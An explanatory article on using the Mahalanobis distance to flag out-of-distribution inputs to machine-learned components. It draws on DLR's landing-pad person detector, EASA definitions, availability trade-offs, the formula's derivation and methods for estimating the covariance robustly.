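# Mahalanobis distance as a test for out-of-distribution inputs, and how to set its cutoff

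## What is an out-of-distribution check, and what does availability mean here?

A machine-learned program, such as a neural network that finds people in photographs, is reliable only on inputs that resemble the examples it learned from. An out-of-distribution check tests each new input for that resemblance. One such check uses the Mahalanobis distance, a classical statistical measure of how far an input lies from the average of the training data, accounting for how the measured quantities vary together. If the distance exceeds a cutoff, the system sets the program's output aside and does something else. A strict cutoff should catch more bad outputs, but it also discards good ones, so the program is usable less of the time.

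An air taxi landing illustrates the parts of an out-of-distribution check. Engineers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, built a detector to look for people on the landing pad. A camera under the aircraft films the pad, a neural network draws a box around each person, and the landing does not start if anyone is there. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and the test flights of October 2022, which used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people.

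The network is the *learned component*, the part of the system that engineers fitted to data (here, aerial photographs from an image database and from earlier flights). A *monitor* is a separate check that runs beside the network and accepts or rejects each input or output. The *fallback*, here a human pilot, is what the system relies on when the monitor rejects.

Take one frame from the twelfth and last flight, for which the team stuck three layers of transparent adhesive tape over the lens to imitate a faulty sensor. The network receives 1280 by 960 pixels, far too many numbers to compare directly with the training images. The monitor therefore reduces the frame to a *feature vector*, a short list of numbers that describes it. DLR's list has four entries, each between 0 and 1:

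- Brightness is the average grey value of the pixels, divided by its maximum of 255.
- Saturation is the average colour saturation on the same scale.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. If p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, the entropy is H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), which the monitor divides by its largest possible value, 8.
- Edges is the share of pixels that reach a value of 25 or more after a filter that responds to abrupt changes in grey.

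When Torens and colleagues computed these numbers for the recorded images, the first three looked much the same with and without the tape, but the edge value was at most 0.01 on the taped flight and at least 0.1 on the flights they compared it with. A monitor with a limit anywhere between those two values would reject every taped frame and accept every clear one. The tape was a severe fault and the only one they tried, so this result does not show how well the edge value would separate subtler faults from clear images.

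When the monitor rejects a frame, a warning light comes on and a counter shows the pilot how many it has rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the raw picture and can judge whether anyone is on the pad. In a full system, a rejection would also disable the automated landing, but the test aircraft had no link between the monitors and the autopilot.

### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

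Low confidence alone may not be a reliable warning of an out-of-distribution input, because the score a detector attaches to each box can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, list "excessive confidence when mispredicting" among the known weaknesses of deep neural networks.

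A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model computes its confidence from a single feature x as 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and every training example had an x between −2 and 2. The confidence is 0.982 at x = 2, the edge of the training range, and 0.999999998 at x = 10, five times as far from zero. No training example supports the second value, because training fit the slope of the curve only to examples within the range, and the formula extends the curve beyond it. A deep network computes a far more complicated function, but training likewise tests it only at the examples.

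A further problem for the air taxi is that the dangerous error, missing a person, may produce no low confidence score to notice, because the network draws no box when it misses someone.

### Specified conditions and training data

The limits engineers set on where a component may operate are easily confused with the range of its training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines terms for both in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of operating conditions under which a learned component is "specifically designed to function as intended". The ODD lists operating parameters with their ranges and distributions, and the range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. *Out-of-distribution* (OOD) data are "sampled from a different distribution than the one of the training data set", while *in-distribution*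 data come from the same distribution. EASA adds that data from another time, place or set of conditions are likely to be out-of-distribution.

Engineers write down the operational design domain (ODD), whereas the training distribution depends on the data collected. DLR's engineers allowed the aircraft to fly at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, but they gave the person detector a narrower ODD of 20 to 50 metres and at most 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of its normal downward position. They based these limits on their training data and engineering judgement.

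The taped frame is inside this ODD but outside the training distribution. The drone was within every flight limit, flying at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down, but the picture was unlike the ones the network had learned from. Dario and colleagues produced the same situation on a larger scale for a network that finds runways during landing. They took 2,212 synthetic test images and applied five kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude did not change, so a monitor that checks only those values cannot detect the corruption.

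A training distribution can also include inputs from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues compared the 12,212 training images of their runway dataset with the ODD for the landing task and found that only 7,868, about 64 per cent, lay inside it. An OOD monitor built from the full set could accept images like the other 4,344, although nobody intended the network to work on them. The team removed those images before training.

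Engineers sometimes narrow the range of inputs specified for a model because they lack data for part of it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a notional take-off function that has to operate from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little data on take-offs below sea level, so the engineers restrict the learned model to altitudes of zero and above. The component that contains the model still has to cover the full range, so it must handle altitudes below sea level in some other way.

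The engineers could have put a blur limit in the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues list blur levels among the environmental parameters that an ODD for an optical sensor may contain, and such a limit would have excluded the taped frame. EASA calls data a *novelty* if they satisfy the ODD as written but would fail it if it had one more parameter. Novelties are much of the reason for an OOD check, because nobody thinks of every parameter beforehand. The DLR team likewise chose its four image properties, after interviewing experts on machine perception, and a fault that leaves all four unchanged would pass.

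EASA asks for both kinds of monitoring in its guidance, though the wording may still change. EASA (2026) opened a proposed new issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August 2026 and has separately proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had not yet responded to the comments on its first set of proposed rules.

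### A score and a cutoff

EASA defines out-of-distribution data by where the data came from, which a monitor cannot determine from a single image. The monitor can only measure how unusual the image looks compared with the training data and then act on the result. Every out-of-distribution check therefore has two parts, the measurement and the action, which are best considered separately.

The *score* is a rule s that gives each input x a number, with larger numbers for inputs less like the training data. The monitor rejects x if s(x) is greater than the *cutoff* t and accepts it otherwise. The system computes the score for every input, but engineers usually fix the cutoff once, before operation.

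The score affects the decision only through how it ranks inputs. Rejecting inputs with a distance above 3, for example, is the same as rejecting those with a squared distance above 9. So no cutoff can fix a poor ranking. Brightness was distributed in much the same way on the taped flight as on the others, so a brightness cutoff strict enough to reject most taped frames would also reject most clear ones. With the edge value, the choice of cutoff hardly mattered because a wide gap separated taped frames from clear ones.

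Real scores mostly fall between these cases. The scores of strange and ordinary inputs overlap, so each cutoff lets some strange inputs through and stops some ordinary ones. Torens and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance as the score for their four features because it accounts for correlations that four separate limits would ignore. They describe its cutoff as a trade-off, since filtering out more images should improve performance but makes detection unavailable more often.

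### Availability and accepted accuracy

Two quantities put numbers on that trade-off. Suppose the system receives n inputs in operation, the monitor accepts a of them, and the learned component is right on c of the accepted ones. Then

availability = a / n, and accepted accuracy = c / a.

*Availability* is the share of operating inputs, or of operating time, for which the system may use the component's output. *Accepted accuracy* is the component's accuracy on the inputs that the monitor lets through. Invented figures for 1,000 frames, on 900 of which the component is right, show how the two behave:

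| Monitor | Frames accepted | Wrong outputs used | Availability | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Rejects 150 frames, 70 of them wrong | 850 | 30 | 85% | 96.5% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The monitor that accepts everything adds no protection. The monitor that rejects everything meets a target of "no accepted errors", but it makes the component useless, and its accepted accuracy is undefined (0/0). The monitor in the middle row removes 70 errors but also rejects 80 correct outputs. Rejecting a correct output is different from a *false rejection*, which is the rejection of an in-distribution input, whether or not the component was right about it.

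Filtering the images from the DLR flights raised the network's accuracy, though the filter was the ODD and not a distance. The team labelled 587 randomly chosen images by hand and counted a box as correct if the area it shared with a true box was at least half the area the two covered together. On all the images, precision (the share of the network's boxes that were correct) was 0.74 and recall (the share of labelled figures that the network found) was 0.51. On the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87. The paper has no such before-and-after figures for the Mahalanobis cutoff.

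The recall of 0.87 covers only the images passed to the network. It doesn't count figures in rejected images, which the pilot has to find. The flights are also a poor guide to availability in service, because availability depends on the mix of inputs a system meets in operation, and the team deliberately flew six of the twelve flights outside the ODD.

### The component may stop while the system carries on

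So far, availability has meant the availability of the learned component, but the whole system can remain available when the component's output is unusable. For example, if the monitor rejects a frame, the pilot may still be able to look at the picture, see that the pad is empty and land the air taxi. If A is the component's availability and B is the share of rejections that the fallback can handle, the system's availability is A + (1 − A)B. With A at 85 per cent and a pilot who can handle 90 per cent of rejections, the system is available 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent without a fallback.

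Availability also depends heavily on whether the component may resume after a rejection. Torens and colleagues raise this as an open question about EASA's guidance, which requires the system to deactivate a component that has left its domain. Their detector handles up to 15 frames a second, so a ten-second approach contains up to 150 frames. Suppose the monitor rejects 1 per cent of frames, independently of one another. If the component resumes at the next accepted frame, its availability is 99 per cent. If one rejection shuts it off for the rest of the approach, the chance that it runs for all ten seconds is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. Successive video frames resemble each other, so real rejections would cluster and interrupt fewer approaches than this calculation implies, but availability would still differ between the two rules.

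An aircraft that can hover for a few seconds and look again loses little when the check briefly rejects its inputs. If the mission depends on the component and rejections are frequent, Torens and colleagues see three options: a more reliable component, a fallback that works nearly as well, or a narrower range of permitted operations. Rapid switching between the component and the fallback is also a hazard. Torens and colleagues also recommend that a system lose functions gradually and with warning.

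## How does the Mahalanobis distance use correlations between features?

The simplest way to check a feature vector is to set a permitted range for each feature separately and reject the input if any feature falls outside its range.

The monitor that DLR flight-tested on its person detector began this way, with two sets of limits on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The first set was fixed and removed very dark or extremely blurred images, which would be poor input for any detector. For the second set, Torens and colleagues computed each property for every training image and fitted a beta distribution to the values (a curve for quantities between 0 and 1, which can lean to either side). They set the limit at a quantile beyond which they judged there was too little training data to trust the network. The aircraft's altitude, speed, camera angle and position also had permitted ranges,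 and a software switch treated the network's boxes as trustworthy only if both the image checks and these flight checks passed.

The twelve flights mostly tested ranges of this kind. The team planned the same route for each, at altitudes from 10 to 80 metres and speeds of 5 or 15 metres per second, and tilted the camera by 45 degrees on two. The camera recorded 6,993 images. The filtering that raised precision and recall doesn't use correlations, and neither does the edge limit that would have caught the tape.

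The flights are evidence for using a separate range for each image property. Torens and colleagues adopted the Mahalanobis distance to get one decision from the four properties, but the flights did not include a fault that showed only in a combination of them, so the argument for the distance over separate ranges is mathematical.

### What separate ranges get wrong

The more features the monitor checks separately, the more in-distribution inputs it tends to reject. Suppose each range passes 99 per cent of in-distribution inputs and the features vary independently. An input passes ten such checks with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904, so the monitor falsely rejects 9.6 per cent of in-distribution inputs. It falsely rejects 3.9 per cent with four features and 63 per cent with a hundred. If the features rise and fall together, the same inputs tend to fail several checks at once, so the total is lower,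 though it can't drop below the 1 per cent that a single check rejects.

Engineers can reject fewer good inputs by widening the ranges. If each of the ten checks rejects only 0.1 per cent of good inputs, the total falls to 1 per cent. But for a feature with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, this moves the limits from 2.58 to 3.29 standard deviations either side of the mean, so each check accepts more extreme values.

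Checking each feature against its own range also misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. For example, suppose an engine has two sensors, one for speed and one for fuel flow. A faster engine nearly always burns more fuel, so the two features have a correlation of 0.9. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. We standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

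In the reading (2, 2), the engine is running fast and burning a lot of fuel, as expected. In the reading (2, −2), it is running just as fast on very little fuel, so a sensor has probably failed. A range of ±3 on each feature accepts both readings. Euclidean (straight-line) distance doesn't distinguish them either, because both are √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 from the mean.

### The formula

The Mahalanobis distance d of an input from the training mean is the square root of

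d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

- x is the feature vector of the input, written as a column of p numbers.
- μ is the training mean, a column that holds the average of each feature.
- ᵀ turns a column into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.
- Σ is the covariance matrix, a table with p rows and p columns. The entry in row i and column j is the average of (xᵢ − μᵢ)(xⱼ − μⱼ) over the training data. On the diagonal this is the variance of a feature, σᵢ². Elsewhere it is the correlation of two features multiplied by their standard deviations, ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ. (The entropy formula used the same letter as a summation sign, but here it names a matrix.)
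- Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ, the matrix that gives the identity matrix when multiplied by Σ. It does the job that dividing by the variance does for a single feature.

Engineers have to estimate μ and Σ from the training data, which can go badly wrong when there are many features.

With one feature, the formula reduces to d = |x − μ|/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several uncorrelated features, d² is the sum of the squares of those numbers. Correlation adds terms that involve two features at once. For two standardised features with values a and b and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

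d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²).

At (2, 2) this is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 4.2. At (2, −2) the middle term changes sign, and the result is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80. The distances themselves are 2.05 and 8.94, although both readings are 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance. How far apart the two readings come out depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | d² at (2, 2) | d² at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
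| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 80 |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 800 |

The second reading's d² is very sensitive to the estimated correlation. If an engineer estimates 0.99 when the true correlation is 0.9, d² for that reading is ten times too large, while d² for the first reading hardly changes.

Rearranging the two-feature formula shows where the 80 comes from:

d² = a² + (b − ρa)² / (1 − ρ²).

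The first term measures how unusual the engine speed is. The second measures how far the fuel flow is from the value predicted from the speed. At a speed of 2, the straight-line prediction is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and readings scatter around that line with a standard deviation of √0.19, or about 0.44. A fuel flow of 2 is 0.2 above the prediction, so the second term adds 0.2 to the 4 from the speed. A fuel flow of −2 is 3.8 below the prediction, or 8.7 standard deviations, so the second term adds 76.

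### Deriving it from ordinary distance

The formula is ordinary distance, measured after a change of axes. The derivation has three steps.

1. Subtract the mean, then rotate the axes until the training data are uncorrelated along them. Such axes always exist, because Σ is symmetric and one can therefore write it as Σ = VΛVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions of the new axes (the eigenvectors of Σ), each of length one and at right angles to the rest. Λ has the variances along those axes, λ₁ to λₚ, on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new coordinates are y = Vᵀ(x − μ).
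2. Divide each coordinate by the standard deviation along its axis, zᵢ = yᵢ/√λᵢ. The training data now have a variance of 1 in every direction.
3. Take the ordinary squared distance from the centre, d² = z₁² + … + zₚ².

In matrix form, the sum in the last step is yᵀΛ⁻¹y, which equals (x − μ)ᵀVΛ⁻¹Vᵀ(x − μ). Since VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ is the inverse of Σ, this is the formula above.

In the engine example, speed and fuel flow rise together along the first new axis, which has a variance of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 1.38. Along the second axis, one rises as the other falls, and the variance is 0.1 and the standard deviation 0.316. The readings (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.83 from the centre. The reading (2, 2) lies on the first axis, so its Mahalanobis distance is 2.83/1.38 = 2.05. The reading (2, −2) lies on the second, so its distance is 2.83/0.316 = 8.94.

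Rotation does not change ordinary distances, so the difference between the two distances comes entirely from the division in step 2. This division makes small departures count heavily in directions where the training data barely vary.

Any linear conversion to uncorrelated features with a variance of 1 gives the same distance, whether or not it uses rotation. One such conversion pairs engine speed with the gap between actual and predicted fuel flow. Plant breeders compare varieties this way. *Assessment of genetic variation in Deenanath grass (Pennisetum pedicellatum L.)*, for example, converts average measurements of the plants to uncorrelated variables and then adds up the squared differences.

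### Units and the shape of the accepted region

Ordinary distance depends on the choice of units. Suppose an engine reading is above average by 200 revolutions per minute in speed and 50 kilograms per hour in fuel flow. The ordinary distance is 206, almost all of it from engine speed. If an engineer records the same fuel flow in grams, the distance becomes about 50,000, almost all of it from fuel flow.

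The Mahalanobis distance stays the same, because the standard deviations change along with the readings. More generally, replace every feature vector x, in the training data and in operation, by Ax + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any fixed vector. A change of units is the case in which A has the conversion factors on its diagonal, and b allows for shifts such as the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance matrix becomes AΣAᵀ, so the new squared distance is

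(x − μ)ᵀAᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ A(x − μ) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Applying an invertible linear transformation A to the features doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, because A cancels when the covariance is recomputed for the new features. This doesn't hold for nonlinear changes, so the choice of features still matters. For example, an engineer who replaces fuel flow with its logarithm will get different distances.

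The rotated coordinates also give the shape of the region that a cutoff accepts. All points at a distance c from the mean satisfy

y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₚ²/λₚ = c²,

which is the equation of an ellipsoid centred on the mean. It extends c√λᵢ from the centre along the i-th new axis, so it is long where the training data spread out and thin where they do not.

With two features, the ellipsoid is an ellipse. For the engine, the ellipse at distance 3 extends 4.13 from the centre along its long axis and 0.95 along its short one. It fits inside the square formed by the two ±3 ranges, touching each side once, and covers about a third of the square's area. Readings in the other two thirds fall within both ranges but have a Mahalanobis distance of more than 3 from the mean. Even (1, −1) has a distance of 4.5.

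### Distance and probability under a Gaussian

If the features jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, their probability density at x is

f(x) = exp(−d²/2) / √((2π)ᵖ |Σ|),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The position x enters only through d. Points at equal distance therefore have equal density, and a larger distance always means a lower density. In the engine example, the density at (2, 2) is about 3 × 10¹⁶ times the density at (2, −2).

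The Gaussian assumption also lets us convert a distance into the share of the population that is more unusual. *On point estimation of the abnormality of a Mahalanobis index* estimates this share for a patient's set of medical test results. Under the assumption, d² follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom, a standard distribution for sums of squares. With two features, the share beyond a distance d is e^(−d²/2). About 12 per cent of readings are more unusual than (2, 2), and about 4 in 10¹⁸ are more unusual than (2, −2).

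The same expression shows that a cutoff of 3 rejects e^(−4.5), or 1.1 per cent, of in-distribution engine readings. The two ±3 ranges together reject between 0.27 and 0.54 per cent. The ellipse excludes two thirds of the square and adds less than one false rejection per hundred in-distribution readings.

### What the distance means without that assumption

Real features are often not Gaussian. DLR's image properties, for example, must lie between 0 and 1, and the team fitted beta distributions to them. For such features, the shares in the previous paragraphs would be wrong, perhaps by many orders of magnitude for distant points. But computing d requires only a mean and a covariance matrix, and two facts about d hold whatever the data's distribution.

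The Mahalanobis distance is the largest number of standard deviations by which any weighted sum of an input's features differs from the training average of that sum. In the engine data, speed minus fuel flow is one such sum. Its variance is 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and at (2, −2) it equals 4, which is 8.94 standard deviations from its average. No other weighting gives a larger number, so the distance at that point is 8.94. Since a single feature also counts as a weighted sum, the distance is never smaller than the largest deviation on any one feature.

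If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data, the average of d² over those data is exactly p, the number of features. At most a share p/d² of the training inputs can therefore lie at a distance of d or more. For the engine, the reading (2, −2) has d² = 80, so at most 2/80, or 2.5 per cent, of the training readings can be that far out. This limit is far weaker than the Gaussian figure, but it needs no assumption about the shape of the data.

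If the features don't follow a Gaussian distribution, a larger distance may not mean a rarer input. Suppose half the training images for a camera were taken on bright days, with a brightness near 0.8, and half at night, with a brightness near 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.3, so nearly every training image has a distance of about 1. An image taken at dusk with a brightness of 0.5 has a distance of 0, although the network was not trained on any like it. No cutoff can fix this, because the dusk image ranks as more typical than the training images.

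Curved relationships cause a similar problem. If fuel flow were lowest at a medium speed and rose at lower and higher speeds, its correlation with speed could be zero. The formula would then treat the two features as unrelated, and combinations that never occur in the training data could get small distances.

### Where the distance came from

The distance began in anthropology. Between 1916 and 1919, N. Annandale and colleagues at the Indian Museum in Calcutta measured 200 members of the city's Anglo-Indian community. The statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis set out to compare this group with Indian castes and tribes and with Europeans. The measurements were of living people, though accounts of the distance's origin often mention skulls.

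In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part II*, Mahalanobis (1931) recalled that he first tried Karl Pearson's "Coefficient of Racial Likeness" and came to distrust it. The coefficient was an adequate test of whether two groups differed, but an unreliable measure of how much they differed, because it contained the factor nn′/(n + n′), where n and n′ are the group sizes. For the same difference in average measurements, that factor is 5 with ten people in each group and 500 with a thousand in each. Mahalanobis dropped the factor and called the resulting measure D². *On the generalized distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936) gave the general statement. He was measuring the distance between the averages of two groups, whereas a monitor replaces one of those averages with a single input.

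Correlations between the measurements became part of the calculation. Mahalanobis (1940), in *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta. Part III*, noted that they "explicitly occur" in the generalised distance and published them for seven measurements of the same 200 people. Among the 145 aged 20 to 48, the highest correlation was 0.63, between nose length and upper face length, because the nose makes up much of the upper face.

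His figures show how checking each measurement against its own range can miss an error. In that age group the nose averaged 50.6 mm with a standard deviation of 4.4 mm, and the upper face averaged 65.9 mm with a standard deviation of 5.2 mm. A record with a nose of 59.3 mm and an upper face of 55.5 mm is two standard deviations above the mean on the first and two below on the second, so it would pass a limit of ±3 standard deviations on each. But it must be a mistake, because the nose is part of the upper face and can't be longer than it. The record's d² on these two measurements is 21.9, compared with 4.9 for a record that is two standard deviations above the mean on both.

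Mahalanobis also checked whether he could treat the data as Gaussian. Each of the seven measurements fitted a bell curve acceptably, and in the full sample none of the 42 relations he tested between pairs departed significantly from a straight line. Properties of camera images need the same checks before anyone interprets distances computed from them as probabilities.

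## How are the mean and covariance estimated, and when do the estimates fail?

The distance formula needs a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and engineers have to estimate both from n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The usual estimates are the sample mean and the sample covariance matrix:

x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

S = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1)

Some software divides by n instead of n − 1. That changes every distance by the same factor, so the ranking of inputs stays the same.

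With p features, the mean has p entries and the covariance matrix, which is symmetric, has p(p + 1)/2 different entries. That is 10 covariance entries for DLR's four image properties, 131,328 for 512 features and about 2.1 million for 2,048, a common number of features in image-recognition networks. A few hundred inputs are enough to estimate any one entry reasonably well. But the distance uses the inverse of the whole matrix, where small errors in many entries can add up to a large error.

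### Too few inputs or redundant features

S has an inverse only if the training data vary in every direction. A set of n points can vary in at most n − 1 directions (two points lie on a line, three in a plane). With 60 inputs and 768 features, at least 709 directions have no variance, and the distance formula would divide by zero.

Redundant features cause the same problem no matter how much data there is. Suppose a monitor records the fuel flow to the left engine, the flow to the right engine and the total. The total minus the other two is always zero, so S has no inverse.

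In practice, rounding usually leaves a little variance, which can be worse because the software then computes an inverse without raising an error. Suppose the difference between the total and the sum has a standard deviation of 0.001 in the training data, and a software update then starts rounding the total to the nearest 0.01. This can shift the difference by 0.005, or five standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance is at least as large as the deviation of any weighted sum of the inputs, measured in standard deviations, so a reading shifted that far has a distance of at least 5 even though nothing is wrong with the engines.

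Small samples also make some directions appear to have less variance than they do. Suppose p = 2,000 uncorrelated features each have a variance of 1. If an engineer estimates S from n = 5,000 inputs, the variances along its axes will run from about (1 − √(p/n))² = 0.14 to (1 + √(p/n))² = 2.7, by the Marchenko–Pastur law. The inverse then gives some directions about seven times the weight they should have. With 50,000 inputs, the range narrows to between 0.64 and 1.44.

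In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) measured how much estimating the covariance from few examples harms a chatbot's ability to detect requests of a kind it was not built for. They trained a language network with 768 features on 60 examples, five of each kind of request, and estimated the covariance from the same 60. They report an *AUC* of 85.0 per cent. This is the probability that a random out-of-distribution input gets a larger distance than a random in-distribution one, and guessing would give 50 per cent. When they kept the network but estimated the covariance from 30,000 examples, the AUC rose to 98.9 per cent, so the features were already good enough.

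Talur and colleagues blame the covariance matrix's lack of an inverse, but most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, which are still too few to make a 768 by 768 covariance matrix invertible. Covering the directions in which requests usually vary seems to have mattered more.

### Four remedies

**The pseudo-inverse** always exists. It divides by the variance in directions where the training inputs vary and ignores the rest, which are the directions in which an input could differ from everything in the training data. In the fuel example without rounding, if a broken sensor gave a total that no longer matched the sum, that mismatch would add nothing to the distance. When n is no larger than p and the training inputs span n − 1 directions, every training input also gets the same squared distance from the mean, (n − 1)²/n, however unusual it is. For 60 inputs that distance is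 58.0.

**Shrinkage** mixes S with a matrix that is safe to invert. The form that Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed in 2004 is

S_α = (1 − α)S + αmI,

where I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance of the features and α is between 0 and 1. The axes of the ellipsoid keep their directions, but each variance λ becomes (1 − α)λ + αm. No variance can then fall below αm, so no direction gets unlimited weight.

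Ledoit and Wolf choose α to minimise the expected squared error of the whole matrix. Their estimate is the sampling noise in S divided by the squared difference between S and mI, capped at 1:

α = min(1, (‖C₁ − S‖² + … + ‖Cₙ − S‖²) / (n²‖S − mI‖²)).

Here Cᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ, S is the sample covariance computed by dividing by n, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. More data reduces the noise and therefore α. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies this method to the features of an object detector.

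Shrinkage weakens real correlations along with false ones, and as α approaches 1 the distance becomes a rescaled Euclidean distance. Shrinkage also adds the same amount to every variance, so its effect depends on the features' units, and engineers should standardise the features first. It helps little in directions with large variance, which the Mahalanobis distance weights lightly. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) treats this as a limit of Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, since the useful signal sometimes lies in those directions.

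**Principal components** are the rotated axes from the derivation of the distance. Engineers keep the q axes with the most variance and sum yᵢ²/λᵢ over only those. This removes the unstable directions, but the distance then misses any real anomaly in them. To catch such anomalies, engineers often set a separate limit on how far an input lies from the space of the kept axes.

**A diagonal covariance matrix** keeps each feature's variance and sets every correlation to zero. With 512 features, it has 512 numbers to estimate instead of 131,328. But the resulting distance can't detect unusual combinations of ordinary values, and detecting them was the reason to use the Mahalanobis distance.

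In the engine example, where the correlation is 0.9, S has an inverse, so using the pseudo-inverse doesn't change the distance.

| Covariance used | d² at (2, 2), normal | d² at (2, −2), faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix, or pseudo-inverse | 4.2 | 80 |
| Shrinkage with α = 0.1 | 4.4 | 42 |
| First principal component only | 4.2 | 0 |
| Diagonal | 8 | 8 |

On real data the loss can be much smaller. Talur and colleagues compared three of the remedies on four sets of requests, again with five examples of each kind. The figures are AUCs in per cent, averaged over 20 repeats:

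| Data | Examples | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage, α = 0.1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad kinds | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 |

The diagonal matrix did about as well as shrinkage, so with so few data, estimating the correlations added little. On the first three sets, the results varied by around 3 points between repeats, too much to rank the three better methods. With 1,500 examples from CLINC150, the uncorrected estimate reached 96.1 per cent, and none of the remedies beat it.

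### Bad training data can hide itself

The remedies so far assume that the training data is free of faulty inputs. Faulty inputs pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the covariance in their direction, which makes their distances look ordinary. Statisticians call this *masking*.

If a share ε of the training inputs are faulty and have the same feature vector, their Mahalanobis distance from the mean is at most √((1 − ε)/ε), however extreme that vector is. The limit is 3 if a tenth of the inputs are faulty and 2 if a fifth are. If a tenth of DLR's training images had come from a taped lens and had nearly identical features, a monitor with a cutoff somewhat above 3 would accept frames from a taped lens in flight.

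*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) shows masking, in which outliers distort the estimates enough to escape detection, in chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines. On two of the measurements, malic acid and proline, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance flags three mild outliers, while a robust version, which limits the influence of outliers, flags eight. The outliers also distort the estimated correlation between the two measurements, which is −0.37 by the ordinary estimate and 0.10 by the robust one. On all 13 measurements, the robust distance flags seven clear outliers, and the ordinary distance flags none of them.

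Network features can have the same problem. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) illustrates how outlying training features that lie in the direction of some out-of-distribution inputs reduce those inputs' Mahalanobis distance.

### The minimum covariance determinant

Hubert and colleagues used a robust estimator called the *minimum covariance determinant* (MCD), which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in 1984. It selects the h training inputs, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant is the product of the variances along the rotated axes and corresponds to the volume of the ellipsoid around the data, as *Real-time outlier detection for large datasets by RT-DetMCD* (2019) explains. The MCD therefore uses the most tightly packed majority of the inputs and leaves out the rest.

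Trying every subset is hopeless. Even the 59 wines have more than 5 × 10¹⁶ subsets of 31. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, takes a shortcut:

1. Draw p + 1 training inputs at random and compute their mean and covariance matrix.
2. Use these to compute the Mahalanobis distance of every training input, and keep the h inputs with the smallest distances.
3. Recompute the mean and covariance matrix from those h inputs, and again keep the h nearest. This "concentration step" never increases the determinant.
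4. Repeat from many random starts, with two concentration steps each. Continue with the ten best until their determinants stop falling, and keep the lowest.
5. Multiply the covariance matrix by a constant, because the central part of the data varies less than the whole.
6. Discard the inputs beyond a cutoff, usually the distance that would contain 97.5 per cent of Gaussian data, and compute the final mean and covariance from the others, with another correcting constant.

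The estimates can withstand up to n − h bad inputs, so a small h gives the most protection, but it also wastes good data. With two features and h set to half the data, the variance estimates before the last step are only 6 per cent as efficient as the ordinary ones on clean Gaussian data, so they need about 17 times as many inputs for the same precision. The last step raises their efficiency to 45.5 per cent.

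MCD also needs more data than the sample covariance. It requires h to be larger than p, and Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five inputs per feature, but even that may be too few. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) fitted both estimators to 5,000 simulated inputs and measured the distances of new inputs from the same distribution. The new inputs had larger distances than the training inputs, and the gap was larger with MCD, including in cases with more than five inputs per feature.

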